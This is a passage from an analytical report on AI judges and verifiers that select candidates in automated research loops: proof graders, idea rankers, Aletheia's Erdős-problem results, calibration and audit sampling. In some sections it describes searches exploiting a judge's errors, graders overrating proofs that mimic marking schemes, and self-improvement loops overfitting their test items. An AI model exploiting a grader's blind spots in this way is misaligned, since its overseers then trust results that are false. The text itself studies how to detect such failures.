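| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Highest expert mark | 4.62 |

Ma and colleagues report that ProofGrader closes 78% of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Recovery is measured from a random pick instead, so it is at least 78% if the correct-or-incorrect labels in the top row choose at least as well as chance. The bottom row is slightly too high because the same marks both select and grade the proofs, so errors that raise a proof's mark can also raise the row's average. Each average covers only 29 proofs and could be off by a point, although comparing methods on the same problems removes some of that noise.

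This result is about the size one would expect from ProofGrader's earlier validation. On a separate set of 435 proofs by three models, its Kendall's τ with the experts, calculated within each problem, was 0.54. If scores and marks were jointly normal, that would imply a correlation of sin(0.54 × π/2), or 0.75, and so a recovery of about 75%. ProofGrader's agreement with experts on ordinary proofs carried over to selection, at least from 16 candidates and when agreement was measured within problems.

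Like GPT-5's coarse scores, the labels "correct" and "incorrect" did badly because they leave many proofs tied. They cannot distinguish an adequate proof worth 5 points from a complete one, or a promising but incorrect attempt from a worthless one.

Ma and colleagues also tried comparing proofs directly, either in all possible pairs or in a knockout tournament. Both methods improved on a random pick but chose worse proofs than ProofGrader did. The paper describes comparisons as needing more computation. Comparing all 120 pairs does, but a knockout needs only 15 comparisons, while ProofGrader marks 16 proofs five times each, for a total of 80 markings. ProofGrader's better choices, together with Landesberg's mixed results, suggest that the information available to the judge matters more than whether it scores or compares.

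The marking scheme was the most useful information. A single run of o3 differed from the experts' marks by 0.96 points on average when it had the scheme and the reference solution, and by 1.68 points when it had neither. Without them, it overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 points by 1.7 points on average, and its scores for proofs worth 5 to 7 points were 0.8 points lower than with them. This narrowed the gap between its scores for bad and good proofs, and it chose noticeably worse proofs in the best-of-n test.

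ProofGrader agrees with the experts partly because it uses the same marking scheme, which a language model wrote. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its marks moved further from the experts'. A discovery loop has neither a reference solution nor a scheme based on one, because nobody has solved the problem. The results for o3 when it saw only the problem and the proof are therefore a better guide to how such a loop would perform.

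A longer search might also exploit ProofGrader's mistakes. The grader sometimes gave too many points to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. Sixteen independent attempts will contain few such proofs, but a loop that rewrites its highest-scoring proofs could produce many more.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on proofs with planted errors. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added subtle errors that should lower the mark by a certain number of points, which gave 48 solutions. Two experts' marks agreed with a quadratic weighted κ of 0.76, a form of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. None of the 20 models tested reached that level.

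Ospanov and colleagues' own method, MABGrader, has a model write an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rates how fair each argument is and devotes more effort to the marks that look most plausible. Its κ was 26.4% higher than ProofGrader's, and its marking error was 14% lower. They measured only agreement with experts, so their results don't show whether MABGrader would also choose better proofs. Planted errors are still a useful addition to best-of-n tests, because a nearly correct proof with one fatal gap is the kind of candidate that survives strict selection.

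### Why selection worked in some experiments and not in others

| Experiment | Strength of selection | Standard for the winners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg, GPT-5 | best of 4 | stored reference scores | small gain |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | best of up to 60,000 | larger reward model | gain, then decline |
| Aminian and colleagues, strong judge | best of up to 256 | language-model judge | large gain |
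| Aminian and colleagues, weak judge | best of up to 256 | language-model judge | decline with many candidates |
| Renz and colleagues | repeated search | classifiers hidden from the search | controls lag or fall |
| Ma and colleagues, ProofGrader | best of 16 | expert marks | most of the possible gain |

A judge whose scores carry little information needs a different fix from one whose errors are exploited by selection. GPT-5's scores in Landesberg's test were weak, but selecting by them still beat choosing at random. Finer scores or a better-informed judge would help there, while softer selection would only reduce an already small gain. In the molecule search and with the small reward models, the scores worked at first but became misleading as selection continued, so stopping earlier or softening the selection makes sense.

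How well a judge ranks candidates also depends on how much they differ. Most of the variation in Landesberg's labels was between prompts, which left little difference among the four answers to each one. Ma and colleagues' proofs ranged from worthless to complete, and a grader given the solution could often tell them apart. Late in a search the candidates become more alike, so the judge's task becomes more like Landesberg's than Ma and colleagues', and range restriction lowers the correlation further.

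Repeated search also tests a judge more severely than sampling does. A molecule search repeatedly modifies its highest-scoring candidates and can move beyond familiar chemistry, so it can work towards a candidate the judge overrates, which best-of-n selection would find only by chance.

None of these experiments combines strong selection with expert marks. Ma and colleagues stopped at 16 candidates, where the curve that peaks at 100 would still be rising. The experiments that went further used other models to grade the winners, and the comparison of highly rated matches in Co-Scientist used questions with known answers. Combining the two need not be very expensive. A system could generate 1,000 candidates per problem and have experts mark, without knowing the scores, only the judge's choice from the first 10, the first 100 and all 1,000, plus one candidate picked at random. This would take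 four marks per problem and show whether quality is still rising at the level of selection a discovery loop uses.

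## What happened when selected candidates were carried out or checked

Testing a research idea can take months, so researchers rarely follow one from a judge's ranking to a finished project. A Stanford group did so in two linked studies. At Google, an AI system worked on open mathematical problems, and experts graded the proofs it had written and passed as correct.

### Choosing 49 ideas from thousands

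*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model with human experts at proposing new ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, such as factual accuracy and programming. After the researchers removed any idea that closely resembled an earlier one, only about 200 per topic remained.

The same model then ranked the full proposals in a Swiss tournament. In each of five rounds, it compared pairs of proposals with similar numbers of wins and gave a point to the one it judged better. The researchers kept the 49 highest-ranked proposals, about 3.5% of the distinct ideas.

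They had validated this ranker on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024, rewritten as proposals. Given pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-4o. ICLR had published its decisions before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The researchers also ran the tournament on all 1,200 papers and compared the conference's review scores of the ten highest-ranked papers with those of the ten lowest-ranked.

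| Rounds played | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, top ten | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
| Average score, bottom ten | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Gap | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

Si and colleagues chose five rounds because the gap was largest there, so the 1.73 gap is probably an overestimate. The gap grew mainly because the bottom ten's average fell. After one round, 600 papers had won their only match, and the ten taken from the top averaged 6.28. After six rounds, only about 19 papers were unbeaten, yet the top ten averaged 6.11. Extra rounds helped the ranker find weak papers, but the table doesn't show that they helped it find the best ones. With only ten papers in each average, noise could hide a real improvement.

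### A person chooses from the same ideas

The study's first author also picked 49 of the generated ideas by hand, and 17 of them were among the ranker's 49. Two random selections from 200 ideas per topic would share about two, so the overlap was far greater than chance, but about two-thirds of the choices still differed.

Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed both selections, along with 49 ideas written by human experts, without knowing where any idea came from. On a ten-point scale, the ranker's picks averaged 4.83 overall, the hand-picked ideas 5.32 and the experts' ideas 4.69. The two AI selections shared 17 ideas, so the 0.49 difference between them comes entirely from the 32 ideas unique to each. The 32 that only the person chose must have averaged 0.75 points more than the 32 that only the ranker chose, which means the ranker passed over ideas that reviewers rated higher.

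Si and colleagues also tested the ranker on the study's own ideas. They took the top and bottom quarters by review score and checked whether the ranker put each idea in the correct half. It did so for 53.3% of them, compared with 56.1% when they used half of the reviewers to predict the other half. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 60 ideas. If so, the ranker placed 32 correctly, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

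The drop from 71.4% to 53.3% does not by itself show that the ranker is worse at judging machine-written ideas, because the two tests measure accuracy differently and the second was harder for people too. Under the same measure, reviewers of the ICLR papers had predicted each other 71.9% of the time. The second test also has range restriction, because many of its ideas were selected for their high scores from the ranker.

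### Forty-three projects

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from those topics, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. The table shows the average scores before and after the ideas were carried out.

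| Criterion | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.05 to 1.98 points, while scores for the human ideas barely changed except for the overall score, which fell by 0.63. The AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four criteria, in the statistical sense. They also ended up below the human ideas on every criterion, but with so few projects, that reversal could be due to chance.

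Poor execution is unlikely to have caused the fall. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and for how closely the project followed the original idea. The participants did weaken six AI ideas, and no human ones, by using automatic scoring instead of the planned studies with human raters, which would have been slow and expensive. One reviewer had called such a study a possible "major contribution" of the idea. But the average fall is slightly larger when those six ideas are left out.

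Luck in the first round of reviews could account for part of the fall. The 24 executed ideas had averaged 5.38 overall, while all 49 of the ranker's picks had averaged 4.83. If the executed ideas came from that set and scored higher only because their reviews were generous, about 0.55 of the 1.98-point fall would be regression to the mean.

Most of the fall in scores seems to come from information that reviewers did not have the first time. They first had to predict an idea's "effectiveness" and could later judge it from results. Several reviewers had written that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded, and then scored it as if they would succeed. In the finished projects, reviewers also found missing comparisons with earlier methods, heavy computing requirements and gains too small to matter. One AI idea required a dataset that does not exist.

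### What this means for expert ratings

Most of the expert panels described earlier rated ideas that nobody had carried out. As with the A/B tests, a judge that reproduced such ratings perfectly would have repeated the experts' mistake. It would have scored the AI ideas 0.79 points higher than the human ones overall, but after execution the AI ideas scored 0.56 points lower.

A discovery loop, however, usually chooses only among machine-written ideas. If experts overrated all of them by the same amount, the loop would still pick the right one, so it only needs ratings that put the ideas in the right order. The evidence on whether expert ratings do this is discouraging but weak. The Pearson correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the 24 AI ideas and 0.16 for the 19 human ideas. The strongest correlation was −0.32, for the excitement scores of AI ideas, which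 would mean that ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

The observed correlation of −0.09 comes from only 24 ideas, so the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.32. Noise in the review scores would also pull the observed correlation toward zero. Each idea had two to four reviews before it was carried out, a little over two on average, and four or five afterward. If two reviews of the same item correlated at 0.2, the average scores from before and after could correlate at no more than about 0.43, even if both sets of reviewers were measuring the same quality. Expert ratings of unexecuted ideas may therefore carry some information about results, but it isn't safe to assume that they carry much.

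Si and colleagues limited the study to prompting methods that one person could test within three months, and they caution that the results may not extend to other fields. The ideas also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date.

### What it leaves open about the ranker

The AI ideas averaged a disappointing 3.41 overall after execution, but the ranker may still have chosen well. The researchers did not carry out a random sample of the generated ideas for comparison, so the size of the benefit from selection is unknown. Selection helped a good deal if typical ideas from the same generator would have averaged 2.5, but made no real difference if they would have averaged 3.4. Co-Scientist's laboratory tests have the same gap, since they included no low-ranked drugs.

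The results also combine all AI ideas in one group. Before execution, the group's overall average was closer to the hand-picked ideas' average (5.32) than to the average for the ranker's picks (4.83), so the group may include ideas the ranker did not choose.

A proper test would take roughly 13,000 hours of skilled work. If the projects' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the ranker's picks are truly half a point better than random ones, researchers would need about 63 ranker-picked projects and 63 random ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each project takes 103 hours.

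### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Mathematical proofs are easier to follow up, because an expert can check one without running an experiment. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 problems listed as open to Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia works through repeated rounds of thinking, verifying and correcting. Its verifier is a learned judge that selects which proofs are good enough to pass on to people. It had no reference solution, unlike the best of the proof graders tested on competition problems.

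| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Proof passed by its own verifier | 212 |
| Clear verdict from human graders | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct but vacuous | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Intended question answered, solution already published | 9 |
| Intended question answered, apparently new | 4 |

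The other 12 of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade. A first human check reduced the 212 to 27 that deserved closer study, and 13 of these held up.

Of the 200 graded proofs, 31.5% were technically correct, 6.5% answered the intended question and 2% were apparently new. Any of these figures could be quoted as the verifier's success rate, but the 2% figure is a partly unfair measure of the verifier because a proof can be valid even if someone published it earlier.

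The 50 vacuous proofs are logically sound but rely on an interpretation that makes the problem trivial. Sometimes the problem's listed wording causes this. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős-75 as listed, but outside experts then pointed out that the statement lacked a condition on the size of the graph. Erdős had omitted that condition in a 1995 paper. A verifier that checks only whether a proof matches the wording will pass such a solution.

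Even the 13 successes needed some human judgment, and a stricter grader might have rejected two of them. In its proof for Erdős-652, Aletheia cited a theorem that the researchers could not find and used the wrong exponents, but the argument worked once they substituted a published version. It answered the first of Erdős-1040's two questions correctly and the second incorrectly.

The count of new results is the least stable. The paper's detailed results list four new solutions and nine already in the literature, while its abstract gives five and eight, figures that a later survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), repeats. Within a week of first posting the paper, the researchers reclassified Erdős-935 as a rediscovery. Other teams have had similar trouble. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems whose published solutions the database had missed, and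 *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős-397 had appeared in a Chinese team-selection test in 2012. The database often lists a problem as open only because nobody had located an existing solution. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had been obscure rather than difficult.

A formal proof checker would remove one of these sources of error by replacing the learned judge with a fixed scorer. In a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof. Kevin Barreto, one of the paper's authors, later formalised the solution to Erdős-1051 this way. Requiring a Lean proof for every problem would have excluded the 137 flawed arguments, but not necessarily the 50 vacuous ones, because a program cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask.

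### A good judge with few good candidates

As with the Automated Reviewer when few papers deserve acceptance, even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can pass mostly wrong proofs. Its sensitivity is the share of correct proofs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong proofs that it rejects. Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 95%, and 2% of candidates are correct. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 are correct and 18 of them pass. The other 980 are wrong and 49 of them pass. Only 18 of the 67 passed proofs, or 27%, are correct. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of all candidates that are correct:

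share correct among those passed = sπ / ( sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π) )

The base rate π is the share of candidates that are correct. If half the candidates were correct, as in many validation sets, 95% of the proofs that the same verifier passed would be correct. At a base rate of 10%, the figure would be 67%, and at 0.5% it would be 8%.

A low yield on open problems could therefore have two causes. The verifier may be as good as ever but receive few correct proofs, or it may be worse at spotting errors in difficult arguments. Both could produce the same yield:

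| Explanation | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Candidates passed | Correct among passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge, few correct proofs | 2% | 90% | 95% | 6.7% | 27% |
| Worse judge, more correct proofs | 10% | 90% | 73% | 33% | 27% |

In the first case, developers need a better generator or a second independent check. In the second, they need to improve the verifier, whose validation on easier problems was misleading.

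The share of candidates passed helps to distinguish the two. Aletheia's verifier passed proofs for 30% of the problems, and 31.5% of the graded proofs were technically correct, which is close to the bottom row. At least 63 problems ended with a correct proof, so at most 637 ended with a wrong one, and the verifier passed at least 137 of those. Its specificity per problem was therefore below 79%, so a base rate of 2% and a specificity of 95% can't explain these results.

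This still does not prove that the verifier got worse on hard problems. Its specificity might be below 79% on easy problems too. Repeated attempts could also produce the pattern. If Aletheia wrote seven independent drafts for every problem and the verifier rejected 95% of wrong drafts, it would pass a wrong proof for about 30% of the problems Aletheia could not solve. Real drafts are not independent, since each correction responds to an objection, but a correction can hide an error instead of removing it.

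*QED* (2026) describes another proof-writing system, whose verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 95% of incorrect ones, about 39% of the proofs it accepted are correct. If it rejects 99% of incorrect ones instead, about 88% are. The low acceptance rate shows that the verifier is strict, but we can't infer from it that the accepted proofs are correct.

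There is some evidence that errors in research-level proofs are harder to detect. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) discusses an Aletheia proof with a well-hidden fatal error. GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting it, partly because counterexamples were hard to find online and were not part of the model's knowledge. This difficulty would arise more often at the edge of current knowledge, but a single proof does not show how often.

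### Data that would separate the explanations

Experts could estimate how many correct proofs the verifier discarded by grading a random sample of its rejections. Without that estimate, nobody can calculate its sensitivity or the base rate of correct proofs. Aletheia's verifier passed no proof for 488 of the 700 problems. Suppose each of the 488 has a written proof and experts find none correct in a sample of 100. The true share of correct proofs among the 488 would then probably be below 3%, or at most about 15 proofs. The verifier passed at least 63 correct proofs, so its sensitivity would be at least about 81% (63 of 78).

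Researchers would also need to measure specificity at several levels of difficulty while holding the base rate fixed. They could give the verifier equal numbers of correct and wrong proofs at each level, all written by the same generator. If the verifier had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity at every level, about 95% of the proofs it passed would be correct. If its specificity fell to 73% on the hardest problems, only about 77% of the proofs it passed at that level would be correct. The hardest level could use problems that mathematicians solved after the verifier's training data ended, since experts could then recognise correct proofs and the verifier could not have memorised them.

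Finally, developers could record every draft and verdict. If the verifier rejects 95% of wrong drafts on both easy and hard problems, but hard problems go through many more drafts, limiting the number of attempts would reduce false passes. If it rejects a smaller share of wrong drafts on hard problems, the limit would help less, because more errors would pass on the first attempt.

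## Calibration and how to check a judge at the top of its scale

A judge can pick the best of n candidates without being calibrated, but developers need calibrated scores to decide how many winners are worth testing. A laboratory would treat a drug with a 95% chance of working very differently from one with a 50% chance.

### Calibration curves

To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort candidates into bands by the probability the judge gave them, and plot the share in each band that was in fact correct. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on a straight diagonal line. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from that line, weighted by the number of candidates in each band:

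ECE = Σ (candidates in band / all candidates) × |average stated probability − share correct|

The table shows invented scores for 1,000 candidates.

| Stated probability | Candidates | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 55 | 11% | 1 point |
| 30% | 300 | 93 | 31% | 1 point |
| 50% | 140 | 70 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 50 | 34 | 68% | 2 points |
| 95% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 45 points |

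The judge's average stated probability is 25.5%, and 25.7% of the candidates are correct. The ECE is only 0.014. But if a search keeps the ten highest-scoring candidates, half of them will be wrong, although the judge gives them an average probability of 95%. Those ten are 1% of the total, so their 45-point gap adds less than 0.005 to the overall ECE. Among the ten alone, the ECE is 0.45.

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) studies systems that choose which adverts to show, and measures calibration on the selected adverts because selection favours overestimates. In its example, people click each of two adverts half the time. A model predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each advert at random, so its predictions are right on average. The system shows the advert with the higher prediction, which is 0.6 three times in four, so the average prediction for the chosen advert is 0.55, above the true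 rate of 0.5.

This is the optimizer's curse again. Predictions can be right on average for each item and still be miscalibrated. In the example, adverts with a predicted click probability of 0.6 get clicks only half the time. If the stated probability were correct at every score, including the highest, choosing by score would not cause overestimates, provided new candidates came from the same source.

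Fan and colleagues shrink the scores towards their average, much like the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. They retrain the model several times to estimate what share of the variation in scores is noise, then shrink the scores by that share. In the example, all the variation is noise, so both predictions become 0.5. Developers could estimate a prompted judge's noise by running it repeatedly, but that would miss any bias that recurs in every run.

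Learned judges can be badly overconfident at the top of their scale. Landesberg asked one for the probability that answer A would beat answer B on 490 pairs. In the highest band, the judge gave A an 88% chance on average, but A won 76% of the time. Probabilities taken from the model's token predictions were worse, averaging 98% in the highest band when A won 61% of the time.

Calibration can also fail when the mix of problems changes. Suppose that, of the candidates a judge rates at 80%, five in six come from easy problems, where 90% are correct, and the rest come from hard problems, where 30% are correct. The 80% rating is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but in a search on a hard problem, only 30% of the candidates rated at 80% would be correct.

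### Right order, wrong distances

Elo ratings can mislead in a similar way. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight language models judge about 25,000 Chatbot Arena matches each and compared the resulting ratings of 55 chatbots with ratings from human votes. The judges mostly got the order right, with Spearman correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points on average, depending on the judge. If one of two evenly matched chatbots is overrated by 63 points, its predicted win rate against the other is 59% instead of 50%.

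The distances were too large. On average, the judges rated the weakest quarter of the chatbots 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. Kargi and Salinas blame the usual practice of recording only who won, which treats a narrow win (9 points to 8) like a decisive one (8 to 2). Their correction has two parts. Steps 1 to 3 fix the ratings, and steps 4 and 5 add a margin of error:

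1. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, once in each order. The difference between the average scores is s.
2. Human votes on matches between other chatbots determine how much a given difference means. The researchers choose the β that best fits these votes in the formula P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)). With β = 0.5, a lead of one point gives 62% and a lead of six points gives 95%.
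3. They calculate the ratings from these probabilities instead of from wins and losses.
4. For 27 chatbots with known human ratings, they divide the judge's error by the rating's standard error, which they estimate by resampling matches. They sort the 27 results and take the 26th smallest, q.
5. The interval for a new chatbot is its rating plus or minus q times its standard error.

Steps 4 and 5 use split conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on cases with known answers. At least 90% of the intervals should contain the human rating, however the errors are distributed, as long as new chatbots are like those used in step 4.

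The average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, and the order of the chatbots hardly changed. The typical interval, which had been between 132 and 261 points depending on the judge, shrank to between 74 and 143. But the score differences may matter less than Kargi and Salinas suggest. Counting every win as 75% of a win reduced the error to 17.5 points, although they chose 75% after trying several percentages on the same data. Much of the improvement may come from treating verdicts as less certain, whatever the score difference.

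The weak point for a discovery loop is the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. When Kargi and Salinas applied the q from one set of votes to a newer set, the intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time, and on a set of French votes, 82%. Recalculating q brought both figures back to about 94%. The corrected ratings still varied most between judges for the strongest chatbots. A search's winners differ systematically from ordinary candidates, so an interval based on ordinary candidates has no coverage guarantee for them.

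### Where to spend 100 labels

Suppose a search produces the 1,000 candidates in the first table and keeps the top ten, and experts can label only 100 of the 1,000. If those 100 are chosen at random, they will include one kept candidate on average, and 35% of the time they will include none.

The alternative is to sample by score band, labelling all ten winners and a random selection from each lower band. The experts should not see the scores.

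| Stated probability | Candidates | Expected labels, random audit | Labels by band | Correct among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (kept) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 70% | 50 | 5 | 20 | 14 |
| 50% | 140 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 30% | 300 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 30 | 3 |

Of the 100 labelled candidates, 38 are correct, but 38% is not an estimate for the whole population because the sample contains too many high scorers. Each band has to count in proportion to its size. If band j has N(j) of the N candidates:

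share correct overall = Σ (N(j)/N) × (share correct among those labelled in band j)

This gives 1% × 50% + 5% × 70% + 14% × 50% + 30% × 30% + 50% × 10%, or 25%, close to the true 25.7%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, stress that the method works even if the scores are badly calibrated. The scores only define the bands, and random sampling within each band does the rest. With n(j) labels in band j, the variance of the estimate is:

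variance = Σ (N(j)/N)² × (1 − n(j)/N(j)) × S(j)²/n(j)

S(j)² is the variance of correctness within the band, roughly the share correct times the share wrong. In the example, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the random audit, so labelling every winner makes the overall figure only slightly less precise.

Dividing the labels equally between bands can make the estimate much less accurate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, using the model's stated confidence to form the bands. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every band received the same number and 2.46 when large bands received more. It was about 2.8 points for a plain random sample. A sensible compromise is to label all the winners and spread most of the remaining labels roughly in proportion to band size. *Augmenting Human Evaluation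 with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that groups in which the model predicts human ratings well need fewer human reviews.

Correlations need weighting too. *Metric Match* (2026) estimates a judge's agreement with people from few labels. One of its baselines calculates the correlation directly from a sample spread evenly over the judge's scores. Such a sample has a larger share of extreme scores than the population, which raises the correlation, the opposite of what range restriction does. If a judge's correlation is 0.7 and its scores follow a normal curve, sampling evenly within 2.5 standard deviations of the average would raise the correlation to about 0.82.

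Some researchers already sample by band. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its judges by giving experts 135 items per score, spread evenly over the judge's score levels and nine models. The experts saw neither the model's name nor the judge's verdict. The paper cautions that the results describe this sample rather than average performance.

The lower bands also provide the controls that Co-Scientist's drug tests lacked. In the example, 14 of 20 labelled candidates in the second band are correct, compared with five of the ten winners. If that difference is real, choosing at random from the top 60 would beat taking the top ten. With so few labels, the difference could easily be due to chance, so developers would need results from more searches before changing the selection rule.

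### Why old labels do not carry over

Labels from the first round of a loop cannot validate the judge in the tenth, because the loop changes the candidates being judged. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured a similar problem that arises when developers upgrade an AI agent but keep the same judge. The main data came from 35 public versions of a coding agent, each run on 250 software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. Judges accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable.

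Developers might try to correct for a judge's errors with rates measured on the old version:

true success rate = (judge's acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose both versions succeed on 40% of problems, and the judge accepts 90% of each version's successes. It accepts 30% of the old version's failures but 40% of the new version's, which look more convincing. Its acceptance rate rises from 54% to 60%, a false gain of six points. The correction based on the old version gives estimated success rates of 40% for the old version and 50% for the new one, which increases the false gain to ten points.

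In Li's data, such corrections raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase may be noise, since the correction divides by an estimate that can be close to zero. Still, developers should label winners from every round and check each round's results separately.

Developers also have to keep these expert labels out of the search for a better judge. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studied models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unused items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Comparing the first and last versions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Expert labels would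 similarly overstate a judge's improvement if developers used them both to retrain the judge and to measure how much it had improved.

### A grader the search never uses

A second automated grader can score far more candidates than experts can. Developers keep it out of the search and use it to score the winners of every round. Falling scores are a warning, as they were with the classifiers that Renz and colleagues hid from their molecule search. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing between language-model policies, selects with a primary jury of models and checks the choice with a separate "shadow" jury.

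However, the second grader may share the judge's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if one model makes a mistake, a second will make the same mistake about 60% of the time. Choosing a grader from another company may not help, because models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

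Small open models made quite different mistakes from the leading models (their errors had a correlation of only 0.07), but they were right on just 66% of pairs. A typical small model would catch a little over half of a leading model's errors but also dispute about a third of its correct verdicts. It could still flag candidates for experts to look at, but its objections alone would not justify rejecting them. A grader that sees different evidence, such as the results of rerunning an experiment's code, may be a better choice than another model reading the same text.

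Adding more graders helps less than it seems. If n graders' errors have an average correlation r, Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent graders they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The combined votes of ten open-model judges with a correlation of 0.21 contained about as much evidence as those of 3.5 independent judges. This does not mean that three or four of the judges could replace the full panel. *Calibrate, Don't Curate (2026)* found that, after recalibration, a full panel gave better probabilities than its few most accurate judges, because disagreement from the weaker judges showed which items were difficult.

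A hidden grader loses some of its independence each time developers act on its scores. If they stop every search when the grader's score peaks, they also select for the grader's errors, though much less strongly than the search selects for the judge's errors, so experts still need to label the winners.

### No errors among 30 winners

Suppose experts check 30 winners and find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)^30, which falls to 5% when e is 9.5%. An error rate of about 10% is therefore still compatible with a perfect record. The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number checked.

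| Winners checked | Upper limit if no errors found | Upper limit if one error found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

These 95% confidence limits apply to future winners of the same kind. If experts have checked all ten winners of a single search, those results are known and the limits do not apply to them.

A search that keeps ten candidates per round needs three rounds to supply 30 winners. Combining the rounds assumes the error rate stayed the same. If it had risen to 20% by the third round, that round's ten winners would still all be correct about one time in nine.

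The limits also assume independent errors, which is doubtful in a loop that builds new candidates from earlier winners. Ten versions of one idea may all contain the same mistake. If 30 winners come from three such families and errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for graders gives an effective number of about 5.5. If the judge made no errors on these winners, the upper limit would then be roughly 40% instead of 10%. Developers can reduce this problem by checking winners from different families.

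### How many labels can a judge save?

Since expert labels are expensive, developers may hope to replace some of them with the judge's own verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, a paper presented at ICLR, proved a limit on how far this can go. The aim is to estimate how often a model's outputs are correct, using a few expert labels and a large number of verdicts. A standard method, prediction-powered inference, uses the labels to measure and remove the judge's bias:

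estimate = average verdict on unlabelled outputs + average of (label − verdict) on labelled outputs

Here a label or verdict is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A refined version gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so that they never make the estimate worse. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels, the judge can save at most a fraction ρ² of the labels. By the theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is, so such a judge can save at most half the labels, however many verdicts it provides.

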